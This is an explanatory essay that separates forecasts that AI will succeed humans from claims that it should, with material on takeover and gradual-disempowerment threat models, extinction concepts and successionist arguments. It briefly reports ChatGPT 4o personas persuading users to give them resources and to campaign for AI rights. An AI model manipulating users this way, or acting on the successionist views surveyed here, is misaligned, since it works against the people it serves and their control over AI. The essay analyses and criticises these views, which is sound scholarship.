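# Will AI succeed humans, and should it? How to tell the claims apart

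## What it would mean for AI to displace humans

The claim that "AI will succeed humans as the dominant life form" restates an old idea, that machines will some day hold the position on Earth that humans hold now. The novelist Samuel Butler raised it in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to "a postbiological world dominated by self-improving, thinking machines" and suggested ways to hasten it. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres disapprovingly quotes Moravec alongside Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, for whom digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. People who dread the prospect describe it in much the same words, as do people who neither hope for it nor fear it and are only guessing where most of the world's thinking will happen.

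The sentence can express several predictions, depending on what "succeed", "dominant" and "life form" mean, and a reader can accept one and reject another. Each term needs a definition before anyone can say what evidence would support the sentence.

### Succeed, dominant, life form

"Life form" is the easiest term to deal with. Biologists have no single agreed definition of life. Textbooks tend to say that living things consist of cells, take in energy to maintain themselves, grow, respond to their surroundings, reproduce, and pass on traits that natural selection can act on. A widely used short definition from NASA calls life "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, fits both definitions poorly. It has no cells or metabolism, and it depends on people to supply its power and maintain its hardware. It does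 respond to its surroundings, and its developers copy it, vary it and keep the variants that work, but that resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. It is therefore not a life form on the common definitions, though someone who defined life purely as information that replicates and varies could count it as one.

Very little depends on whether AI is a life form. A reservoir can displace a village without being alive. If software ends up holding the land and making the laws, humans have lost both, even if biologists classify the software as a machine. A defender of the sentence can replace "life form" with "kind of agent" and keep the rest of the claim. The exception is a person who welcomes successors *because* life would continue in them, since that reason requires AI to be alive. However, philosophers who say what ought to continue more often pick consciousness or moral standing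 than life as such.

To succeed someone is to come after them, whatever has happened to them. A new king usually succeeds a dead one, while a new president usually succeeds someone still alive. So "AI will succeed humans" could be true whether humans are dead or have only lost their positions. The word can also imply a rightful claim, as when an heir succeeds to an estate, so listeners may hear approval when the speaker may have meant only a forecast. In the neutral sense, a *successor* is an artificial or radically altered being that takes over a role humans now hold. (The philosopher David Roden has a detailed view of how much alteration it takes before an altered human stops being human.) *Displacement* is humans' loss of numbers, resources, control or existence to successors. Each of these losses can happen without the others.

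Most people who apply the remaining word, "dominant", to AI are relying on an analogy with animals. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop, gives a short version ("x-risk" is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). The argument is that humans control the natural world because they are more cognitively capable than other animals, so when both want the same land, humans tend to get it. The next premise is that AI will overtake humans in cognitive ability. The conclusion is that humans will lose control over the future, and with it most of what would have made that future worth having. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarizes it as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans", and adds that the logic is far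 from airtight.

AI Impacts lists three objections to the argument. The first is that elephants are much cleverer than moths but do not obviously dominate them. The second is that "cognitive ability" is too broad a term, since a calculator is better than anyone at sums but has no power over people. The third is that human dominance may owe less to individual brains than to culture, the human habit of storing knowledge and passing it on. The culture objection is weaker than it seems, because software can also store and share knowledge, and can do it by exact copying. The elephant objection is stronger, because it shows that intelligence brings dominance only under further conditions, such as competition for the same things, which the argument does not spell out. The argument's weakest step is probably the last one, from humans losing control to the future losing its value, because it needs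 a further premise about what the new rulers would do or be.

Still, the argument supplies a usable meaning: the dominant party is the one whose wishes prevail when wishes conflict.

### Five measures of dominance

Humans do more thinking than gorillas, use more land and energy, can get along without them, decide what happens to them, and are in no danger of being wiped out by them. AI could gain some of these advantages over humans without gaining the others.

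Forecasts about AI usually concern the share of thinking that humans do. In this sense, AI would displace humans as they came to do a smaller fraction of all research, planning and writing, regardless of who benefits from it. Displacement would be practically complete when removing every human contribution hardly changed the total.

The signs that AI is displacing humans in the use of resources are energy, land and materials going to ends that no human chose, and prices that shut people out. High consumption alone isn't enough, since a data centre can use as much electricity as a city while doing work for people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how humans might lose influence without any AI takeover, proposes tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. It also distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people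 stay rich, and may grow richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy because AI systems have outbid them for land and energy.

Today's economy would stop if people stopped working and spending. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, by Kulveit and colleagues' figures, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Humans would no longer be economically necessary if a general strike left output unchanged. A related idea is functional extinction. *Extinction*, a glossary entry by IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, defines a species as functionally extinct when its numbers fall so low that it no longer has functional importance. The biological term does not cover humans becoming unimportant without a fall in their numbers.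 Economically unnecessary people may still have power, as pensioners do by voting in large numbers even though they produce little.

Control over collective decisions is the hardest of the five to observe, partly because writers on AI seldom say what they mean by control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable and whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion. On this definition, control comes in levels. A firm can lose control over how its vans are routed but keep control over whether to have vans. One party can also lose control without another gaining it. If AI systems disrupted the food supply badly enough, people would lose control over whether they eat, and the systems would gain nothing from it.

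Handing over a task is different from losing the power to take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts humans as permanently disempowered only when they have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. Delegation alone falls short, since people may keep the right to decide and the option of replacing the system. *Disempowerment* therefore means the lasting loss of human influence over what happens, whether or not humans survive. A failed reversal would reveal it, for example if a legislature voted in earnest to take a function back from AI systems and the systems kept performing it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest counting the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, which would measure delegation. A rise in that fraction would be a reason to test whether reversal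 still works, because a veto that nobody has tried to use is weak evidence that it does.

Survival has the plainest test, which is whether any humans are still alive. According to the IPBES entry, conservationists list a species as extinct only when no reasonable doubt remains that every individual has died.

The measures can disagree. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in a fully AI-run economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Cattle are numerous despite having no such influence. Conversely, a pandemic could wipe out *Homo sapiens* even if AI dominated nothing.

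### When intelligence is 99% artificial

The share of thinking deserves a worked example, because it yields the most dramatic figures and the fewest consequences. Suppose the human population stays at 8.3 billion and everyone goes on living as before. Suppose data centres also come to run artificial minds, each of which does as much thinking as one person. For artificial minds to make up a fraction *s* of all minds, their number has to be

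8.3 billion × *s* / (1 − *s*).

That comes to about 75 billion for 90%, about 822 billion (8.3 billion × 99) for 99%, and over 8 trillion for 99.9%.

The claim that most future intelligence will be artificial is a forecast of a ratio. Whether humans survive, whether they keep any say, and whether the result is good (which depends on how one ranks the possible outcomes) are further claims that need their own arguments. If 822 billion artificial minds existed alongside everyone now alive, intelligence on Earth would be 99% artificial without anyone having died. Those artificial minds might spend their time on protein chemistry, under contract to human laboratories that can switch them off, or they might run every ministry and every army. The share would also be 99% in a world with 8.2 billion artificial minds and 83 million humans, where 99 out of every 100 people now alive were gone.

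Even the ratio is less certain than it looks, because nobody agrees on what to count. A trained model is a file of numbers, and a company can run a million copies of it at once, which could count as one mind or a million. One copy might answer a question and stop after four minutes. Another might run at fifty times human speed, and it is unclear whether it should count once or fifty times. The same problem arises in the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy of uploaded people, which Kulveit and colleagues summarise. Competition fills that world with mostly short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals, so a headcount could come out in the billions or in the dozens.

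"Human-equivalent" was meant to settle this, but the count still depends on whether it measures output, computation or experience. If it measures output, the answer varies by task. Machines passed 99% of arithmetic long ago, and nobody felt displaced. If it measures computation, the 822 billion figure is as uncertain as estimates of how much computing a brain does, which differ by several orders of magnitude. If it includes only minds that experience something, a civilisation of unconscious machines counts as zero, however much it gets done. An economist has good reason to count output and a moral philosopher to count experience, so they could report 99% and zero for the same data centre and both be right.

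### What counts as extinction

Whether humanity would survive AI depends on who has to survive. Torres's book *Human Extinction* (2023) distinguishes at least six meanings of "human extinction". Three matter most for AI. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. The other kinds are demographic extinction (the population falls to zero), phyletic extinction (the species ends by turning into another) and premature extinction (humanity ends before achieving something it should have).

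| Scenario | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone and nothing takes their place | Yes | Yes | No, since there are no successors |
| Humans engineer a new species of descendants, then dwindle away | Yes | No | Depends on the descendants |
| An AI that wants only to make paperclips kills everyone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Machines without consciousness outlast humans | Yes | No | Yes, for anyone who thinks value requires consciousness |

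The paperclip row is odd because the AI kills everyone and yet prevents final extinction, since the AI itself counts as a successor. Someone who opposes only final extinction therefore need not object to the killing of everyone now alive.

Mantella (2026), in *La dictadura del futuro*, uses a simpler contrast between the end of the species and the loss of the properties that people value in it. On that looser reading, normative extinction can happen to humans who are still alive. Mantella's example is the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, where *Homo sapiens* survives but has lost its humanity.

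Most people use *extinction* in its default sense, the end of *Homo sapiens*. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, points out that many futurists count whatever successors humans may have as part of "humanity". Two people can therefore both say they oppose human extinction while one wants to preserve the species and the other would be content to see it replaced. Torres had earlier applied this point to a May 2023 statement released by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and signed by the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" without specifying which kind of extinction. Torres reads a number of the signatories as caring only about final and normative extinction. The wording permits that reading, but the evidence for it comes from what people in those circles have written elsewhere,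 and Torres grants that not every signatory shares the outlook.

Torres distinguishes what is bad about Going Extinct, the process, from what is bad about Being Extinct, the state that follows. Someone who objects only to the process is concerned with the suffering and early deaths, so they might have little objection if people had fewer children each generation while machines took over. Someone who also objects to the state will want to know what replaces humans and whether it makes up for the people who never lived.

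Emulated humans are a hard case for all of these definitions. An emulation, or upload, would be a software copy of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as the original did. If every biological human had died and a billion emulations were running, terminal extinction would have happened but final extinction would not, and it would be unclear whether humans had survived.

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, gives some reasons to define humanity by more than biology. Suppose a virus took away everyone's ability to reason. The species would survive without art, science or complex language, but many people would say that humanity had not. Or suppose a catastrophe left one couple who could feed themselves and reproduce but never rebuild the population. Humanity would seem to be over, even though the species was not yet extinct. If such cases show that "humanity" means certain abilities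 and achievements, then emulations count as survivors. Finneron-Burns recognises that a group with no humans in it could also count. An AI that was not copied from any person, but that reasons and composes music, would continue humanity just as well. Anyone who wants to count emulations but not that AI needs an extra condition, such as memory of a human life, and has to explain why it matters. Mantella suspects that almost anyone in the West would give up membership of the species if they could keep the capacity to feel, think, speak and judge. That is a guess about other people's opinions, and only a carefully worded survey could test it.

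The answer also affects how much intelligence counts as human. If the 822 billion artificial minds were emulations of people, 99% of intelligence would be artificial, but all of it would count as human under the wide definition.

Civilisational collapse differs from extinction, though talk of "the end of humanity" tends to blur the two. Sienicki and Sienicki define irreversible collapse as the permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or restore a viable human civilisation, possibly with humans still alive. An argument that humans will go extinct must also explain why every group fails, even though people live scattered over the planet in very different conditions and can adapt. A financial crash or even a world war is not enough by itself. How much the difference between collapse and extinction matters is disputed. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99%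 of people, and one that kills everybody. Torres reports that most people see the larger gap between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was far larger, because only the second rules out all future people. Collapse can also happen without displacement. If the power grids fail and no AI system outlasts them, humans have lost a great deal, but AI has not taken their place.

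In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) study extinction rather than catastrophe in general because extinction is comparatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. They also hold that AI could conceivably cause extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. If so, the cleverer rival in the second-species picture is only one way AI could end humanity.

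### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could displace humans gradually, without any AI system plotting to do so. The best-known stories of AI displacement instead involve a sudden seizure of power.

They begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present. One reason is that people deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, they think, is that these systems cannot run without people. Shops sell coffee to people who have money, and people have money mostly because somebody needs their work. States depend on citizens for taxes and soldiers, so even autocrats have a reason to keep them fed and schooled. Police and soldiers can refuse orders. Ideas that ruin the communities that hold them tend to disappear with those communities.

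In this scenario, AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for human work and judgement. A firm that insists on human oversight falls behind one that does not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Companies and workers stop investing in skills that machines will soon have, which speeds up the change. As human participation becomes optional, companies and states have less reason to treat people well. People's deliberate means of controlling them also weaken, since workers who are easily replaced have little leverage when they strike. Meanwhile, existing bad incentives, such as the profit in addictive products, remain, and AI systems follow them more effectively than people did.

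Problems in one system spread to others. Companies that profit from automation spend the proceeds on lobbying and shaping opinion. A government funded by taxes on AI profits comes to resemble oil states, which can neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from elsewhere. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential catastrophe even if everyone is comfortable, and they think it could lead to extinction if people lose the means to feed themselves. Critch, whom they quote, personally estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

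Job loss is the easiest part of displacement to grasp, and some accounts stop there. In the flowchart of *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), widespread use of AI pushes humans out of paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the machines and paying everyone an income would keep people fed but move the problem from the economy to politics, because people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They make a similar point about checks and balances in general, which is that one system can restrain another but can equally well corrupt it, as the tobacco industry did for decades with policy and public attitudes.

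The main objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that in such scenarios feedback runs only one way, with each loss causing the next, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies interpret what is happening to them and form movements and counter-movements. Different countries go different ways, and trends reverse. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a social upheaval before the AI arrives.

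This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, protest and regulation and give reasons for expecting each to lose its force. But they do not estimate how strong the resistance would be or when it would come, and the timing matters a great deal. Early on, people still have all their leverage, and a slow process ought to give them time to use it. The warning signs may come late, however. Workers do not usually revolt while their pay is rising, and in one simulation-inspired sketch in their paper, wages rise for a while as automation proceeds, then collapse before it is complete.

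So the objection is a good reason to doubt a smooth, unopposed decline, but a much weaker reason to expect humans to stay in charge. Jedlička argues that the future could go in more directions, not that it would turn out better. A mass movement against AI might restore human control over it, but it might also give a frightened government its strongest reason so far to replace its police with machines that cannot refuse an order.

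## Mild and strong claims, and questions that separate them

Whether people would fight to keep their place is a question about what will happen. Whether they should is a question about what is good. Speakers on succession often answer one of these and let listeners suppose they have answered both, so it helps to set the possible claims out from weakest to strongest:

1. Most intelligence will be artificial.
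2. Humans will lose control.
3. Humans will die out.
4. It would be acceptable for AI to replace humans.
5. It would be better than humans carrying on without successors.
6. People ought to bring it about.

The list is this report's own way of sorting claims, not a published scale. It opens with the *mild claim*, the forecast that most future intelligence will be artificial, which leaves open whether humans survive and whether the change is good. Claims that replacement is acceptable, better or a duty are versions of the *strong claim*, the value judgement that artificial successors should replace humans or that it would be acceptable if they did. Forecasts of lost control and of extinction are neither mild nor strong in this sense. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that humanity will die out because of AI is making a drastic prediction, but is usually appalled by the prospect.

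The order is only rough, since a philosopher can think replacement would be an improvement while expecting it never to happen. An outcome can also be better without it being right to bring it about. The world might be better with no hereditary disease, but it would still be wrong to sterilise the carriers. Speakers also differ in what they find acceptable. One has in mind a *handover*, the deliberate transfer of governing authority to AI with humans still alive, while another has in mind an Earth with no people on it.

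Even "replacement" can be a mild claim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will take over some or most of the tasks people now do, without upsetting the existing economic and geopolitical order. Its adherents range from very optimistic to pessimistic about this. The paper's "extinction doctrine" covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment. So a report that somebody "believes AI will replace humans" might mean that they expect human extinction, or only that they expect AI to do some of the work people do now.

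### Martin Rees's forecast

The cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, made a fairly pure form of the mild claim in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015). Rees argues that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of "wet" brains, and that human brains may already be near the limit, whereas silicon is not limited in this way. Machines might need decades or centuries to overtake humans, but either is less than a millionth of the time still ahead. Over that time, the thinking done by human-type brains will be "utterly swamped by the cerebrations of AI". He expects most of AI's thinking to happen in space, because machines do not need a biosphere and have more room to build there.

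The forecast leaves open whether the outcome would be good. Rees mentions that AI might treat humans as an encumbrance and that humans might merge with computers, but he predicts neither. The forecast also doesn't require human extinction. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Rees called it more plausible that humans will continue on Earth, with some setbacks and some evolution, while life spreads beyond it and redesigns itself.

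Rees overreaches in one place, where he claims that AI will swamp human thought on any definition of "thinking". This ignores definitions that count only conscious thought. He takes the possibility of unconscious machines seriously in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, where he and the astrophysicist Mario Livio repeat the forecast and suggest that it may come true within a century or two. They write that the future looks bleak if the machines are "zombies" with no inner life, but that if they are conscious, "we should surely welcome the prospect of their future hegemony".

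That is a bold value judgement, but its premise is stated openly, and Rees and Livio would be welcoming machine dominance, which humans might live to see. Rees's remark for BBVA OpenMind that post-human evolution could be "even more wonderful" than the Darwinian kind might, on its own, make him seem an enthusiast, but the 2015 essay alone gives no grounds for thinking so.

### From "will" to "should"

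Even a certain forecast does not establish whether the outcome is good or bad. An oncologist who predicts that a patient will die within six months is not saying that the patient should. On the usual reading, David Hume made the general point in 1740 that a conclusion about what ought to be does not follow from premises that are only about what is. Anyone who moves from "AI will replace us" to "AI should replace us" is therefore also relying on a value judgement.

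The added value judgment is easy to miss because it usually appears alongside a forecast. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks arguments about AI risk into their steps, puts "forecasts and evaluations" of AI as protector or successor under a single heading. Four of its speakers argue that AI can carry Earth-origin life beyond Earth, which is a prediction. Whether that prediction is reassuring depends on whether the listener wants Earth-origin life of any kind to continue or wants human descendants.

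The writer David Shapiro, who used to see humanity as a stepping stone to machine life, separates these questions in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). Shapiro accepts that machines will surpass people at nearly everything that matters, and that nothing in physics makes the human form the pinnacle of intelligence. But Shapiro argues that even if machines *could* replace humans, it doesn't follow that they will or should.

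Some speakers use inevitability as a premise to close the gap. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit's essay on why such ideas spread, quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who say the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. If they are right, trying to prevent the revolution is wasted effort, but it doesn't follow that sooner is better, and they themselves say that choice is still open. Old age is inevitable too, and most people would like to put it off. Inevitability is also hard to reconcile with the claim that people ought to bring replacement about, since nobody has a duty to bring about something that will happen anyway, such as the sunrise.

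Shapiro doubts that replacement is inevitable, arguing that humans are a self-centred species, so nobody will make money by selling humanity's replacement and "No AI God will get investors". This is not very convincing, because in the gradual scenario each firm invests only in cheaper labour, not in replacing humanity. Shapiro considers a version of that reply, in which people make one compromise a year until little that is human remains, and answers that they might just as well use superintelligence to perfect the human form. That possibility makes replacement uncertain rather than unlikely.

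Evolution is another premise. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022 to speed up the development of AI. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, Verdon argues from thermodynamics: matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy, futures in which it has done so are more likely, and e/acc aims to help the process along. Even if the physics is right, the last step needs the premise that people should want what the universe tends towards, and the universe also tends towards burnt-out stars. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel reports that Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion" and speaks of "having faith" in this drive, which suggests that the missing premise is a matter of faith. A more Darwinian version holds that the fitter species deserves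 to inherit. But fitness is success at leaving descendants, which tapeworms also achieve, so it doesn't show what a species deserves.

The appeal to greater value is more serious because it is a premise about what is good. Successors might be happier, wiser or more richly conscious than humans, so that a world full of them would contain more of whatever matters. But even if successors were more valuable than humans, it would not follow that they should replace humans. Shapiro calls the step from superiority to taking over the cosmos "a non sequitur from hell", and holds that humanity would have to be inferior, unworthy and irredeemable before replacement made sense. Those conditions are too strict, because an advocate could think humans worthy and still believe that a galaxy holds more good if machines use all of it.

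This advocate does need to assume that value adds up regardless of whose it is, and that humans and successors compete for the same space. The advocate also needs a reason why sacrificing one group for a larger total is permissible. Samuel rejects the first assumption, arguing that value is always value to someone and that humans are valuable to themselves. That is a good reason for humans to prefer humans, but conscious machines could give the same reason for preferring machines, so it does not show that an impartial judge would side with humans.

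Kulveit lists other premises that lower our view of humanity instead of raising our view of AI, such as the idea that our treatment of animals and the environment makes it fair for something better to take over. Another argument is that AIs are our children and should naturally inherit from us. Children do usually inherit, but we don't normally expect their parents to give up their place early. Kulveit thinks successionist ideas catch on because they relieve a tension for people who are building a technology they believe to be dangerous but would like to be heroes. This may be true, but it doesn't settle whether the arguments are sound. One reader objected that a critic could write much the same essay about the appeal of AI safety.

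### What counts as AI successionism

*AI successionism* is the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that people should let it take their place. Beyond that, published definitions differ on who the successors are and how much someone must approve of the succession to count as a successionist.

Samuel, writing in Vox, defines successionists strictly, as people who think that AI is the next step in cosmic evolution, that it is wrong to hold the machines down or even to align them with human values, and that people should hand over the world to them, "Even if that means we go extinct." This is a claim about what people ought to do, and it treats extinction as a loss to accept rather than the aim.

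Kulveit's definition is looser. It covers ideologies that present the replacement of humanity not as a catastrophe but as "some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable outcome". Since any combination will do, someone who thinks replacement is inevitable and not a disaster would seem to qualify, even without thinking it an improvement. Chin and colleagues also define successionists broadly, as people who advocate *allowing* AI to succeed humanity. Some of them explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but remain open to a future in which digital species replace humanity as we know it. As a more extreme case, Chin and colleagues mention Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion around an AI "Godhead". Worship suggests submitting to AI's control, but it is not obvious that such a believer would also want humans gone.

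In *Full speed ahead!*, the statistician Olle Häggström uses the word in passing for people who favour AIs replacing the human race. This usage requires approval but not a plan of action.

Torres (2026) gives the narrowest definition in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*. Torres defines successionists as people who want to build autonomous AIs from scratch that displace humans the way an invasive species displaces an island's native species. This definition excludes people who want to *become* the successors by uploading their minds or merging with machines.

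| Definition | The successors | Weakest view that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit | AI | Replacement is inevitable and no catastrophe |
| Chin and colleagues | AI | People should allow replacement |
| Häggström | AI | Replacement is something to favour |
| Vox | AI | People should hand over the world, even at the cost of extinction |
| Torres | Autonomous AI, not transformed humans | People should build AI that displaces them |

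Rees's 2015 essay meets none of these definitions. Rees and Livio's article is harder to classify, because someone who would welcome the hegemony of conscious machines comes close to meeting the looser definitions but is far from meeting Torres's.

Torres defines AI successionism narrowly in order to criticize the label. Torres argues that it hides a wider preference for *posthumans*, descendants of humans, by birth or by manufacture, that are no longer human, since many people who reject AI successionism would be glad to see transformed humans run the world. Torres distinguishes two steps, creating posthumans and then replacing humanity with them. Those who accept the first and reject the second hold the *coexistence view*, that successors should exist alongside humans. Torres finds this view implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would go on using up resources,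 so posthumans would have little reason to keep them.

One of Torres's examples is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that mind uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out. Calling such a person pro-extinction therefore depends on the prediction that coexistence between humans and posthumans would fail. If the prediction is right, people working towards posthumans are working towards human extinction, whether they know it or not. But that doesn't show they want extinction, just as a driver who wrongly believes the brakes work doesn't want to crash. The prediction is also open to question, because humans spend money preserving many species that are no use to them, although they have wiped out many others.

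### Ranking four futures

"I want humans and AI to flourish together" doesn't fully show where a speaker stands. In the *four-outcome comparison*, the speaker ranks four outcomes: humans and successors, humans only, successors only, and neither. Like the list of claims, the comparison is an improvised tool, and the scores that follow are invented to show how it works.

There are 24 ways to rank four futures without ties. Six of them put coexistence first, and three of those six rank successors only above humans only. So two people can both sincerely want coexistence most, but if they had to choose between successors only and humans only, one would choose successors and the other would choose humans alone for ever. They can sign the same open letter, but they will disagree as soon as coexistence looks doubtful.

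It usually does look doubtful, which is why the sizes of the preferences matter as well as their order. Suppose coexistence is worth 100 and humans only is worth 60. Building successors leads to coexistence if it goes well, but with probability *p* the humans die out and only the successors remain, a future worth *S*. Someone who goes by expected value will take the gamble when

(1 − *p*) × 100 + *p* × *S* > 60,

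which for any *S* below 100 means *p* < 40 / (100 − *S*).

| Value of successors only (*S*) | Highest acceptable chance of human extinction |
|---|---|
| 70 | Any, even certainty |
| 50 | 80% |
| 0 | 40% |
| −100 | 20% |

The row for 50 is surprising because this person prefers humans only to successors only, 60 to 50, and would truthfully say so, yet would accept up to an 80% chance that everybody dies. Losing is only 10 points worse than never trying, while winning is 40 points better. For someone who sees no value in a world of machines alone, the limit is 40%.

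A high tolerance for risk does not show that a speaker is fond of the successors. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, it might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching it right away rather than never would then increase expected lifespan whenever (1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, where *p* is the chance of annihilation. This holds for any *p* below about 97%.

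In this comparison, coexistence scores 1,400, a future with only humans scores 40, and one with only successors scores 0. Bostrom deliberately leaves the moral status of digital minds out of the calculation. The tolerance for risk comes entirely from how much living people stand to gain, so it shrinks quickly if they stand to gain less. With 60 years of life instead of 1,400, the same formula gives a limit of 33%. The 97% also assumes that the only choice is between now and never. Much of the rest of Bostrom's paper is about when waiting for safer AI is worth the deaths in the meantime.

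Häggström finds the paper alarming but agrees that Bostrom has not joined the successionists. Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what people care about besides their own well-being. If the average person were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse would be worth a chance of living to 1,000, Häggström expects they would dismiss the question as absurd rather than answer 95% or even 1%.

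A low tolerance is just as hard to interpret. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. If this came from an expected-value calculation with coexistence scored at 100, it would fit scores of 98 for humans only and 0 for successors only, but also scores of 99 and 50, so the tolerance alone doesn't reveal either score. Häggström also points out that it matters whether the number applies to a single risk or a repeated one. If every new model carries its own 2% risk, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

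Another fault in the comparison is that it treats "successors" as one thing, when they might or might not be conscious. Someone who, like Rees and Livio, thinks everything depends on this might score a world of conscious machines at 80 and a world of unconscious ones at 0. At even odds, the successors-only outcome is worth 40, and the limit on acceptable risk is 67%. If this person became sure that the machines were conscious, any risk would be acceptable. If they became sure that the machines were not, the limit would fall to 40%. The limit therefore changes with this person's opinion about machines, even if their values stay the same.

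The scores also rate only where the world ends up, so they don't identify people who think a planet of machines would be fine but killing people to get it would be unacceptable. They also rely on the assumption that coexistence lasts. A speaker who gives it 100 while privately expecting humans to fade out within a century has scored the wrong future. Torres's argument gives us a reason to ask how long the coexistence is supposed to last.

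### Other questions to put to a speaker

These arguments rely heavily on inevitability, so one test is to ask what the speaker would want if replacement were avoidable. Suppose a button would prevent AI from ever replacing humans, have no downsides, and preserve all the other benefits of AI. Would the speaker press it? Someone who was only forecasting should have no objection. A refusal suggests the strong claim, though it might also come from reluctance to decide for everybody, and people can answer a hypothetical question without having to act on it. Someone might also refuse because the button is permanent. Kulveit, who regards successionism as false and dangerous, allows that a much wiser future humanity might want a handover. A person who agrees might reject a permanent ban but accept one that lasted a thousand years.

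The button is an improvised test. A better-established one, at least for risky technology in general, is to ask whose consent replacement would need. Häggström explains why this is hard to answer. Giving every individual a veto would in effect forbid any project that affects many people, but the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks anything less should not be called informed consent, because people cannot opt out. Häggström settles for collective consent to superintelligence, given either by a solid majority of the world's population or through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. Kulveit is stricter about extinction and denies that people alive today have any right to choose it for everyone who might come later.

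Someone who would go ahead with replacement without asking people holds a much stronger claim than someone who would wait for a vote. But consent concerns who may decide, so people who disagree about whether replacement would be good can still agree to hold a referendum and accept the result. Consent can also be manufactured. Kulveit observes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an older chatbot model, already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, although they had not made much progress in moral philosophy. Requiring consent also raises a problem for keeping things as they are, since nobody has voted for the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would reduce.

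Asking what evidence would change a speaker's mind helps show which kind of claim they are making. Someone making a forecast should revise it in response to facts about computers and brains. Rees and Livio should stop welcoming the machines if it were proved that the machines are not conscious. If no fact about the successors would make a difference, the speaker may hold replacement as a basic value, or may simply not have thought about it. The test is unfair to some people, because someone who wants humanity to continue unconditionally is not necessarily dogmatic for failing to name an experiment that would change that wish. A speaker can also always name evidence that nobody knows how to collect, such as evidence of machine consciousness.

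A person's actions can be poor evidence of which claim they hold, because the same action can fit many motives. According to Vox, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in a social media biography and invested in Verdon's company, which aims to build the world's most efficient computers. Someone who only expected a good return would also have invested. Kulveit says that most people advancing AI know the basic arguments for its dangers and carry on, often because they think it better for the good guys to get there first, or because they think the risk is small. None of those reasons involves wanting humans replaced. Actions are most informative when the person gives something up, as when someone who says they want replacement prevented turns down a well-paid job that would hasten it.

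The simplest check is to restate the claim precisely and ask whether the speaker would endorse it. The closest published method is the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed on Econlib in 2011. Paul Krugman, another economist, had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan suggested testing this by joining a chat room with five liberal social scientists, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan considered passing a real but imperfect sign of objectivity, and warned that the people compared should come from the same field.

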